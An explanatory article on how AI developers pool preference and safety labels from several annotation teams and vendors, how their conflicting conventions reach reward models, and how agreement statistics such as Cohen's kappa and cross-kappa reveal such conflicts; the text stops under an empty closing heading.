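# How AI models reconcile conflicting labelling conventions from different annotation teams and vendors

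## How labels from several annotation teams reach a model

Companies train AI assistants partly on judgments of the assistants' responses. An annotator, usually a paid worker but sometimes another AI model, reads a response and labels it, for example as better than another response or as breaking a safety rule. Large developers collect hundreds of thousands of these labels, often from several annotation teams, some in-house and some at outside firms (vendors). Each team follows written instructions, called a guideline, and forms its own habits for cases the guideline leaves open. The rule a team actually applies is its convention. Because guidelines and habits differ between teams, a model trained on the pooled labels may see two opposite labels for the same response, each correct under the convention of the team that gave it.

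### Labels and guidelines

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid workers to chat with a model. At each turn, the worker picked one of two candidate replies, and the conversation continued from there. Some projects also have annotators rate how strong the preference is. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and gathered three to five independent judgments of each pair.

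A safety label records whether a prompt or response broke a safety rule and, if so, which one. Annotators can give safety labels and preference labels in the same sitting. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documentation of six families of language models, describes how annotators for Meta's Llama 2 chose the better of two responses and also marked whether one, both or neither was safe.

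Merging datasets combines labels made under different guidelines, which range from many pages to almost nothing. Under the NVIDIA guideline, annotators rate each response on five axes, with a written description for the points on the scale, and skip some types of prompt, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which gathered preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, annotators followed their own opinions rather than an outside rubric. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Projects also differ on which tools annotators may use. Wang and colleagues encouraged web searches and banned language models, whereas annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), another preference dataset, could consult leading chatbots under strict rules.

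### From labels to an assistant

Developers seldom train an assistant on preference labels one by one with a human in the loop. They first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and produces a single number, the score. To fit the scores to the labels, most use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It ties the chance that response a beats response b to the gap between their scores r(a) and r(b):

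P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to 1. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

Training then looks for scores under which the recorded choices were likely. For a label on which the annotator chose a over b, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

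loss = −ln P(a beats b)

and the training algorithm lowers its average over all the labels.

Suppose the current scores are r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1. The gap is 1, so the reward model puts the probability that the annotator prefers a at 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose a and 1.31 if the annotator chose b. Each label also changes the gap, with a force proportional to the probability the model had assigned to the other outcome. The label for a widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and the label for b narrows it with a force of 0.73. The formulas have no term for who gave the label or which instructions they followed.

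Developers treat the strength of a preference in different ways. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2, so that a strong preference required a wider gap in scores than a weak one. Labels from a team that often marks responses as "significantly better" therefore push scores further apart than labels from a team that chooses milder ratings, even if the two teams always pick the same winner.

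Next, the assistant writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many rounds, this moves the assistant towards the conventions behind the reward model's labels. Wang and colleagues trained the same assistant, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, against two reward models. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, it scored 62.4 before this training, 87.0 after training with the reward model built from their English-language labels, and 69.8 with the one built from their multilingual labels. The training prompts also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the annotators, but the choice of preference data clearly matters a good deal.

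Developers also use safety labels to train classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block unsafe text while the assistant is running. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products released that September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same model weights. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards, including classifiers that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users of Mythos 5.1. A conflict between safety conventions can therefore affect both the assistant's training and the classifiers around it, and may be resolved differently in each.

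### Why developers use several teams

The most obvious reason for using several teams is volume. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, produced about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. An exchange is not the same as a label, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate answers. Still, it seems unlikely that so many people worked under one supervisor with one reading of the rules. Anthropic refers to "data work platforms", in the plural, whose workers select preferred responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

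The work is also split by language and expertise. For the NVIDIA dataset, one of the few whose makers name their suppliers, Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for the General, STEM and Code parts, and Translated, a language-services company, did so for the Multilingual part. Of the 40,476 items, 8,063 came through Translated, about a fifth. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM part, work experience in software engineering for Code, and fluency in the language for Multilingual. The instructions also varied by part. Code annotators had to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style, and Multilingual annotators had to mark down a response in the wrong language.

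Developers sometimes divide the work by risk. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the consortium used its own members and annotators hired through a firm called KODA.AI. Only annotators from one member institute, NASK, who had extra training in ethics and safety, handled prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial subjects, so the labels for those prompts reflect just one team's judgment. All annotators went through a calibration phase with individual feedback and group discussions, which should have helped them interpret the guideline more consistently.

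*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert with material current to 2026, describes how a developer buys preference data. The developer first finds a vendor, which can be hard for a newcomer because vendors are short of capacity and favour large or famous customers. The two sides sign a contract, then agree on instructions, including corner cases and priorities. Labels arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks for a smaller contract. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, because the early ones serve partly for calibration. Developers must book work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A developer that runs short of data halfway through may have to find a second supplier or wait, and each new contract requires another round of instructions and calibration. Many newer teams avoid this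 process by using AI feedback, in which a language model does the labelling. The model's prompt then acts as the guideline, and changing the prompt or the model can abruptly change the labelling convention.

### What drops out when the labels are merged

A label usually reaches a reward model as only a prompt, two responses and a choice, without the team, the date or the version of the guideline. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that influenced a label but is not in the model's input. Its first example is the annotator's identity, since developers combine annotators' data anonymously. Another is the date, if people's preferences shift with the day or the month.

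Losing the record of which guideline version an annotator followed can matter as much as losing the record of which team they belonged to. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, relied on about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork or through Scale AI. According to Chalkidis, the guidelines changed during the project. The contractors prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If their labels were pooled without dates or guideline versions, the contractors would simply appear to have changed their minds.

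A developer may well keep all this in its own database, but outsiders can rarely tell. Chalkidis found that developers disclose little about how they select and train annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which draws on his survey, states that reports on major models virtually stopped covering annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The paper calls for developers to collect such metadata so that they can balance assignments beforehand and reweight labels afterwards. Neither source shows what companies store privately, but a standard reward model does not receive the information, whether or not a copy exists elsewhere.

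In the NVIDIA data, the vendor behind each label can still be identified because each part had only one vendor. Labels from the three Scale AI parts cluster around "better", whichever response was preferred, while those from Translated cluster around the middle, with more "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would have made the responses closer in quality. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of older ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered, but so did the Code prompts, whose labels show the firmer pattern. This slightly favours the vendor explanation, but vendor and language changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

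### HH-RLHF, a dataset with two sets of instructions

The best-documented merger of this kind is HH-RLHF (short for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback"), the dataset that Bai and colleagues published with their 2022 work. For the helpfulness part, workers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. In training, the other reply then counted as the better one.

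The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds, which used improved models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. Nearly all the harmlessness labels are therefore for output from the earliest model, so the instruction an annotator followed is correlated with the date of collection.

HH-RLHF's annotators were divided by task, not by company. They came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and from Upwork, and Bai and colleagues often invited people who found the harmful material upsetting to switch to the helpfulness task. If an annotation team is a group working under the same instructions, these were two teams with some of the same members. Despite this overlap, their labels conflicted enough that a reward model trained mainly on one part of the data did much worse than chance on the other. The published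 files keep the parts separate, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that when a developer trains one reward model on both, the objective behind each comparison becomes hidden context. Meta later mixed HH-RLHF into the training data for Llama 2's reward models, together with preference data from OpenAI, votes from online forums and its own annotators' labels.

### The medicine example

Real datasets rarely show two teams labelling the same responses under public rules, so this example is invented. A parent asks an assistant how much of a common fever medicine to give a four-year-old, and there are three candidate responses. The full answer (F) gives the dose by body weight, the time between doses and the daily maximum. The cautious answer (C) explains what the dose depends on and refers the parent to a pharmacist or doctor for the amount. The refusal (R) declines to discuss doses at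 all.

Team A supplies 60% of the labels. Its guideline favours complete answers wherever the information is standard and printed on the packet, so it ranks F first, then C, then R. Team B supplies the other 40%. Under its guideline a specific dose for a child is medical advice that an assistant must not give, and a referral is better than a bare refusal. It ranks C first, then R, then F. If the developer also asks for safety labels, Team A marks F as safe and Team B marks it as a violation. (Under the NVIDIA guideline, annotators would skip the prompt and leave no label.)

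Suppose that each team labels all three pairs equally often and never makes a slip. The pooled preference labels are then as follows.

| Pair | Team A (60%) | Team B (40%) | Pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| F against C | F | C | 60% for F, 40% for C |
| F against R | F | R | 60% for F, 40% for R |
| C against R | C | C | 100% for C |

Every annotator in this example followed instructions correctly. Without the team column, though, the pooled percentages are the same as those from a single team whose members disagree about F. In a real file, a 60–40 split could also come from careless work, an ambiguous prompt or a difference of values among annotators. Whatever the cause, a reward model that gives each response one score cannot rank F both first and last.

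## Conflicting conventions, error, ambiguity and differences of value

A conflict of conventions exists when two annotation teams each apply a rule consistently and the two rules give opposite labels on some items. A team applies its rule consistently if the same annotator, or a colleague on the team, would nearly always give an item the same label again. If A(x) is the label that Team A's convention gives to item x, and B(x) is the label that Team B's gives, the teams conflict on every item where A(x) ≠ B(x). In the medicine example, the teams conflict on F against C and on F against R, but not on C against R.

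Ordinary agreement statistics can make such a conflict look like guesswork. Two labels for F against C drawn at random from the pool match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though two labels from the same team always match.

### Three other kinds of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreements over safety labels by cause. In an operational failure, an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly. In policy ambiguity, the rule's wording allows more than one reading. For instance, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur. In value pluralism, people hold different views of what counts as harm.

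The causes have different remedies, but a majority vote treats them all alike. The table adds conflicting conventions to these causes and illustrates each one with the medicine example.

| Kind | What happens | In the medicine example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of conventions | Two teams consistently apply different rules | Team A's rule allows a dose printed on the packet, and Team B's forbids it | Choose one rule, or record which team gave each label |
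| Operational failure | An annotator misreads or mishandles the task | An annotator labels the parent's question instead of the response | Training and quality control |
| Policy ambiguity | One guideline allows two readings | "No medical advice" leaves open whether a packet dose is advice | A clearer guideline |
| Value pluralism | Annotators hold different views of harm | One worries more about an overdose, another about an untreated fever | A decision about whose views count |

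The first row describes a pattern in the labels and the other three describe causes, so they can overlap. Two companies may write different rules on purpose, a vendor may train its whole workforce on a misreading of the rules, or two team leaders may interpret the same vague sentence in opposite ways. In each case, the resulting practice is a convention once everyone on a team applies it consistently.

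If annotators recorded which rule they had in mind, the cause of a disagreement would often be clear, but few projects collect this information. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators don't usually keep track of the guidelines they rely on, so the link between rule and label is lost. The paper found only one earlier project, on detecting antisemitism, that required annotators to say which guideline applied to each item.

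### The DICES cases

We can test these distinctions on real labels from the DICES dataset. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to label each of 350 conversations in which a user tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The annotators answered a series of safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" marked it unsafe. In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations.

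Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small set of readable rules to each annotator's labels and another to the experts' labels, then looked at where the rules differed. They describe three patterns, each with an example that the experts had labelled safe.

Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues call this an operational failure, since the annotators were supposed to judge the reply. But the instructions may be partly to blame. Although the interface highlighted the last reply, the questions, as Aroyo and colleagues describe them, were about whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, bias or misinformation. An annotator who took that literally would have judged the whole exchange, so the case looks more like ambiguity. Carelessness may also have played a part. Aroyo and colleagues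 dropped 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label for every conversation. The 43,050 labels that Oesterling and colleagues report include the labels from those 19.

Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. In a third pattern, some annotators considered follow-up questions unsafe because they invited the user to say more about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues classify both patterns as policy ambiguity, because the policy didn't specify whether deflecting or asking a question was good enough. They grant that the annotators who objected to deflection had a point.

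Yet deflection also appears in the same paper as a difference of values. When Oesterling and colleagues compared age groups, Millennials' labels supported a rule against kindly changing the subject after a false claim. In one conversation that fit this rule, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot spoke warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Education also seemed to matter. Annotators with a college education labelled a suggestion of tea for a cough as unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it as safe.

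The same behaviour can count as ambiguity when we compare individuals and as pluralism when we compare groups. Labels alone can't show which it is. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why, and they make no causal claim about age or education. A better test would be to clarify the guideline and ask the annotators again. If they then agree and are content with the rule, the wording was probably the problem. If they apply the rule but still think it wrong, the difference in values remains, even though the labels no longer show it.

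The experts may have followed a different convention from the crowd. They disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of conversations, and in most of these cases (30% of all conversations) the experts said "unsafe" and the majority did not. Random errors would probably have split more evenly between the two directions, so it seems more likely that the experts applied a stricter threshold for harm, especially since they also write guidelines for annotators.

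### When clarifying a rule means choosing a value

Fixing an ambiguous guideline is sometimes only a matter of clearer wording. For example, an instruction to judge only the chatbot's last reply would have removed much of the confusion in DICES without taking a side on what is harmful.

Other clarifications do require taking a side. Oesterling and colleagues take an example from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a policy that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". People disagree about what equality requires and when it should give way to freedom. Making the policy more precise would mean choosing some of these views over others.

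The same happens in the medicine example if both teams start from the sentence "Do not give medical advice." Suppose the developer adds that information printed on the packet isn't advice. A parent at two in the morning then gets the dose, and some parents will misjudge the child's weight and give too much. If the developer instead adds that this information is advice, fewer parents will make that mistake with the assistant's help, but others will wait for a pharmacist to open while the child has a fever. Both versions of the guideline are clear, but they differ in which risk the developer accepts and for whom.

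### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether a disagreement is a fault depends on what the developer wanted from the annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two aims. Prescriptive annotation tries to encode one belief, which the guideline spells out, and discourages annotators from using their own opinions. A social media company needs this kind if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. A researcher who studies how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to use their own opinions, so the dataset works like a detailed survey.

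Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast by randomly assigning 60 annotators in the United Kingdom to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts came from an older dataset, and the researchers picked only posts on which the original annotators had split two to one. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second group answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech in a detailed guideline. The control group got the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

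| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The detailed guideline made a large difference, but the short definition made none, even though its prompt also asked about criteria rather than personal feelings. Annotators with little guidance seem to have relied on their own views.

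High agreement within a team doesn't rule out a conflict with another team. If two vendors each had a detailed guideline, both could reach an internal kappa of 0.78 and still contradict each other wherever the guidelines differ. Training each team well would even increase the conflict.

Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in a prescriptive project as a "call to action", because either annotators applied the guideline wrongly or the guideline was inadequate. A conflict between teams is then a defect that the developer should remove. Röttger and colleagues also warn that no guideline covers every case, so some personal judgment always remains. In a descriptive project, a disagreement may be the information the researcher wanted. It may also be a mistake, which is harder to detect because no right answer is specified.

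Problems arise when a developer pools data of both types. For example, annotators in the five-country preference survey gave their own opinions, whereas NVIDIA's annotators followed a detailed guideline. The merged labels would neither represent a population's opinions nor consistently follow one rule.

### Extension, evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three possible reasons why a developer should pay attention to annotators' judgments.

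Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI's InstructGPT project fits this description. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If two teams conflict, the designers can overrule one or both. The conflict may still be useful, because it can reveal a case the designers haven't decided.

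Under *evidence*, annotators know something that the designers don't. Coyne places Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless project here because it let workers interpret those words for themselves and didn't select workers for agreement. The meaning of a conflict then depends on what the labels are evidence of. On a factual question, at least one team is wrong, and the developer should look for more expertise or perhaps trust the majority. If the question is about a community's standards, the split may be what the developer wants to measure, so a percentage is better than a single winning label.

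Under *authority*, annotators have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". The developer can't dismiss a dissenting group's labels as noise without undermining the reason for consulting that group. Majority rule is a natural starting point for the decision that still has to be made, but it must be justified as fair, particularly if the same group keeps losing.

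The 60–40 split in the medicine example reflects how many labels the developer bought from each team, so neither community standards nor authority would justify it. Unless the teams happen to represent the population in those proportions, Team A's larger share is not evidence of public opinion and does not give the team a mandate.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own procedure, because he doesn't think one role fits every question. He treats the accuracy of a medication dose as a matter of evidence, the assistant's tone mainly as a matter for its designers, and political controversies as a matter for representative annotators. For response F, this would separate whether the dose is correct from whether an assistant should state it, which a single preference label mixes together. Teams A and B may agree completely that the dose is correct, but they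 disagree about whether an assistant should state it, and a pharmacist's knowledge of the dose won't settle that.

Vague instructions can also mix the roles within one team. InstructGPT's annotators were instructed to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could take this as a request to apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. He suggests that such confusion may partly explain the low agreement in many projects, although he doesn't test this. The control group results in Röttger and colleagues' experiment fit his suggestion, since annotators given a short definition disagreed about as much as those asked for their opinions.

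### Disagreement within one person

All this assumes that annotators would give the same answer twice. Perhaps many wouldn't, in which case some apparent conflicts between teams are just unstable answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether preference labels reflect real preferences, takes this objection from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers often had little relation to each other.

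Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often individual annotators rated similar prompts inconsistently in two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

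These numbers probably overstate the problem. PRISM annotators were scoring responses, so different scores for the same prompt make sense if the responses differ. The main PRISM analysis found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 (19.9%), and only 65 of the 136 had identical responses. The median of 56.4% is much closer to the rate in a far larger pool in the paper's appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. That pool was also selected by prompt similarity.

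PluriHarms avoids this difficulty because people rated the prompts themselves, but in four of the seven pairs of prompts analysed, the researchers thought that one prompt was more harmful than the other. A 15-point gap in those pairs could be good judgment. For the three pairs that they considered equivalent, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

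The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator rated an identical prompt and response from the same model more than once and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no real preference. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on which aspect of the response stood out. Because they selected only cases where the score had changed, these proportions don't measure how common either problem is among all labels.

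Unstable answers may not always cancel out when they are pooled. In PluriHarms, annotators whose scores varied less within a topic rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. In simulated majority votes of five people, excluding the more variable annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Variation within a topic is an imperfect measure of instability, though, since someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts will also have variable scores.

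This only partly explains away conflicts between teams. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that consistency checks cannot detect annotators who read a criterion differently from one another but apply their own reading consistently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass the checks.

If every annotator departs from their team's rule 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, the same person will give a repeated item two different labels 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Two members of the same team will disagree at the same rate. On an item where the rules conflict, members of different teams will disagree 82% of the time. Repeated items therefore provide a baseline for how much disagreement comes from unstable answers, but the developer needs both teams to label the same items to find the conflict.

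### Items, annotators or the form of the task

If most disagreement came from items that are hard to judge, a developer could remove most of it by dropping those items. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 items from HH-RLHF, split evenly between its helpfulness and harmlessness parts. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and had two of them label each item. The same annotators worked in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of two responses, or neither, and said how large the difference was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

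Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. Weighted kappa also corrects for chance, but counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. But annotators disagreed on different items in each format. An item's level of disagreement in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its level in the other, and the overlap between the two sets of most disputed items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every setting, and that disagreement depends largely on the form of the task and the choice of annotators.

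Individuals also changed their answers between formats. The preference implied by a person's separate ratings matched their direct choice only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, and reversals made up about 12% of cases.

However, nobody repeated the same format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the instability that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. With only two labels per item, chance also strongly affects which items look disputed, and this would lower the overlap even if some items really were harder than others. The results are good evidence against relying on a fixed list of "difficult" items, but weaker evidence that the format causes the changes.

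Dsouza and Kovatchev derived labels from several language models with up to 8 billion parameters by comparing how well each model predicted the two responses. Most of the model pairs they compared agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.8, but the items on which models disagreed hardly overlapped with those on which the human annotators disagreed. These models were small even at the time, and larger ones agreed more with humans, so current models may well agree with humans more closely.

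A developer with several vendors does best to treat the task format as part of the labelling convention, because two teams given the same definition of quality could still produce different preferences if one rates responses separately and the other compares them side by side.

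## How much annotation teams and their rulebooks disagree

The simplest measure of disagreement is raw agreement, the share of items that two teams label the same way. It can be high even when the teams' labels are unrelated. If two teams each mark a random 5% of responses as unsafe, they agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²), almost always because both chose "safe".

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

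κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is how often the teams would agree if each assigned "unsafe" labels at random, at its own overall rate. The two random teams would score about 0, the chance level, even though they agree on 90.5% of responses.

### Two tables with 80% agreement

Neither measure shows whether two teams follow different rules. Suppose Teams A and B label the same 100 responses and make mistakes in both directions equally often.

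| Balanced disagreement | Team B: unsafe | Team B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: unsafe | 20 | 10 |
| Team A: safe | 10 | 60 |

Now suppose instead that Team B has a stricter rule, and that every disagreement comes from it.

| One-sided disagreement | Team B: unsafe | Team B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: unsafe | 20 | 0 |
| Team A: safe | 20 | 60 |

Raw agreement is 80% in both tables. With balanced disagreement, each team marks 30 responses as unsafe, so p_e is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52. With one-sided disagreement, Team A marks 20 and Team B marks 40, so p_e is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56 and kappa is 0.24 / 0.44 = 0.55.

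For the same 80% agreement, kappa is slightly higher when Team B is always the stricter team. The teams then mark different numbers of responses as unsafe, so they would match less often by chance, and the formula makes a smaller correction for chance agreement.

The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If all 20 were random slips, equally likely to go either way, the chance of them all pointing in the same direction would be about 1 in 500,000. But conflicting rules can also produce disagreements that are evenly split. Team A might forbid medicine doses and Team B might forbid swearing, with ten responses of each kind in the sample. Even if both teams applied their rules perfectly, the table would look the same as one full of random slips. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know how well the members of each team agree with one another.

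### Comparing agreement between teams with agreement within them

In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) introduced a way to measure disagreement between annotation teams. They objected to the common requirement of a kappa of at least 0.6, which many subjective tasks can't reach however carefully people work. They proposed instead having two groups label the same items and using each group as a reference for the other.

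The measure is called cross-kappa, and it uses only pairs of labels in which one label comes from each team:

cross-kappa = 1 − d_o / d_e

Here d_o is how often the two labels differ when they are for the same item, and d_e is how often they differ when the items are paired at random. If each team gives one label per item, cross-kappa is the same as Cohen's kappa. It becomes more useful when each team gives two or more, because we can then divide by the agreement within the teams:

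normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(κ_A × κ_B)

κ_A and κ_B are the kappas among members of Team A and among members of Team B. A normalized value near 1 means that people on different teams agree about as well as people on the same team. In the balanced table, if each team also had an internal kappa of 0.52, the normalized value would be 1 and there would be no sign of a conflict. In the one-sided table, if each team had an internal kappa of 0.9, it would be about 0.61.

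Wong and colleagues tested the measure on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched the same videos and used the same form, so only the raters differed. Three of their comparisons show how the numbers can differ.

| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
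| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City agreed moderately well with one another about which faces showed contentment, as did raters in Kuala Lumpur, but the two groups agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. A quality check within either city would have missed this. For awe, agreement between the cities (cross-kappa) was low mostly because raters within each city didn't agree among themselves.

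The measure gives the size of a difference but not its direction or cause. Wong and colleagues left confidence intervals to later work. The measure also needs at least two labels per item from each team, and many projects don't pay for that many.

The same comparison can show that two groups share a convention. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited online labelled TikTok material for hate speech, and an expert relabelled 120 of the items through the same two-question interface. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Individual crowd workers agreed more with the expert (average kappa 0.65) than with one another (0.47), so most of the disagreement was within the crowd. But with only one expert, we can't tell how consistent the expert was.

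### Experts and crowd workers

Preference labels allow ties as well as "better" and "worse" judgments, which makes comparisons between teams harder to interpret. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated in-house annotators, trained over several rounds, with annotators hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. They gave the same judgment on 70% of the pairs and opposite judgments on 4.5%, or about nine pairs, so most of their disagreements were over whether one response was better at all. When the researchers counted only "better" and "worse" judgments, the figures rose to 77% and 6.5%.

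*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) makes a much larger comparison using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. Jha found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, although the dataset's makers had assumed that annotators within a group don't vary.

When two experts disagree on a label, neither has a majority. An analyst who wants a single label must therefore choose a tie-breaking rule, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

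| Items and tie-breaking rule | Pools' labels differ | Pools pick opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Only items where both pools are unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| All items, a split counts as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| All items, first response over second over tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| All items, second response over tie over first | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| All items, first response over tie over second | 49.8% | 16.8% |

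Jha therefore based the main result on the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, which made a tie-breaking rule unnecessary. The experts and the crowd gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one pool called a tie. The 2.5% in the second row is essentially the same set of about 265 reversals as a share of all 10,461 pairs.

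Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, because items with unanimous labels are probably easier. But random variation could also produce a figure this large. If each annotator in a single pool independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time, two pairs of annotators drawn from that pool will both be unanimous on 46% of items, and will be unanimous for opposite responses on 5%. Reversals would make up 11% of the items on which both pairs were unanimous, even though everyone came from the same pool. So unanimity between only two annotators is weak evidence that they share a rule.

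Results were similar on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Its creators and a group of recruited experts had judged some of the same answers. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%, or about 21.

Jha tried two more datasets without success. Each PRISM conversation has only one participant, and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

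### What experts and crowd workers reward

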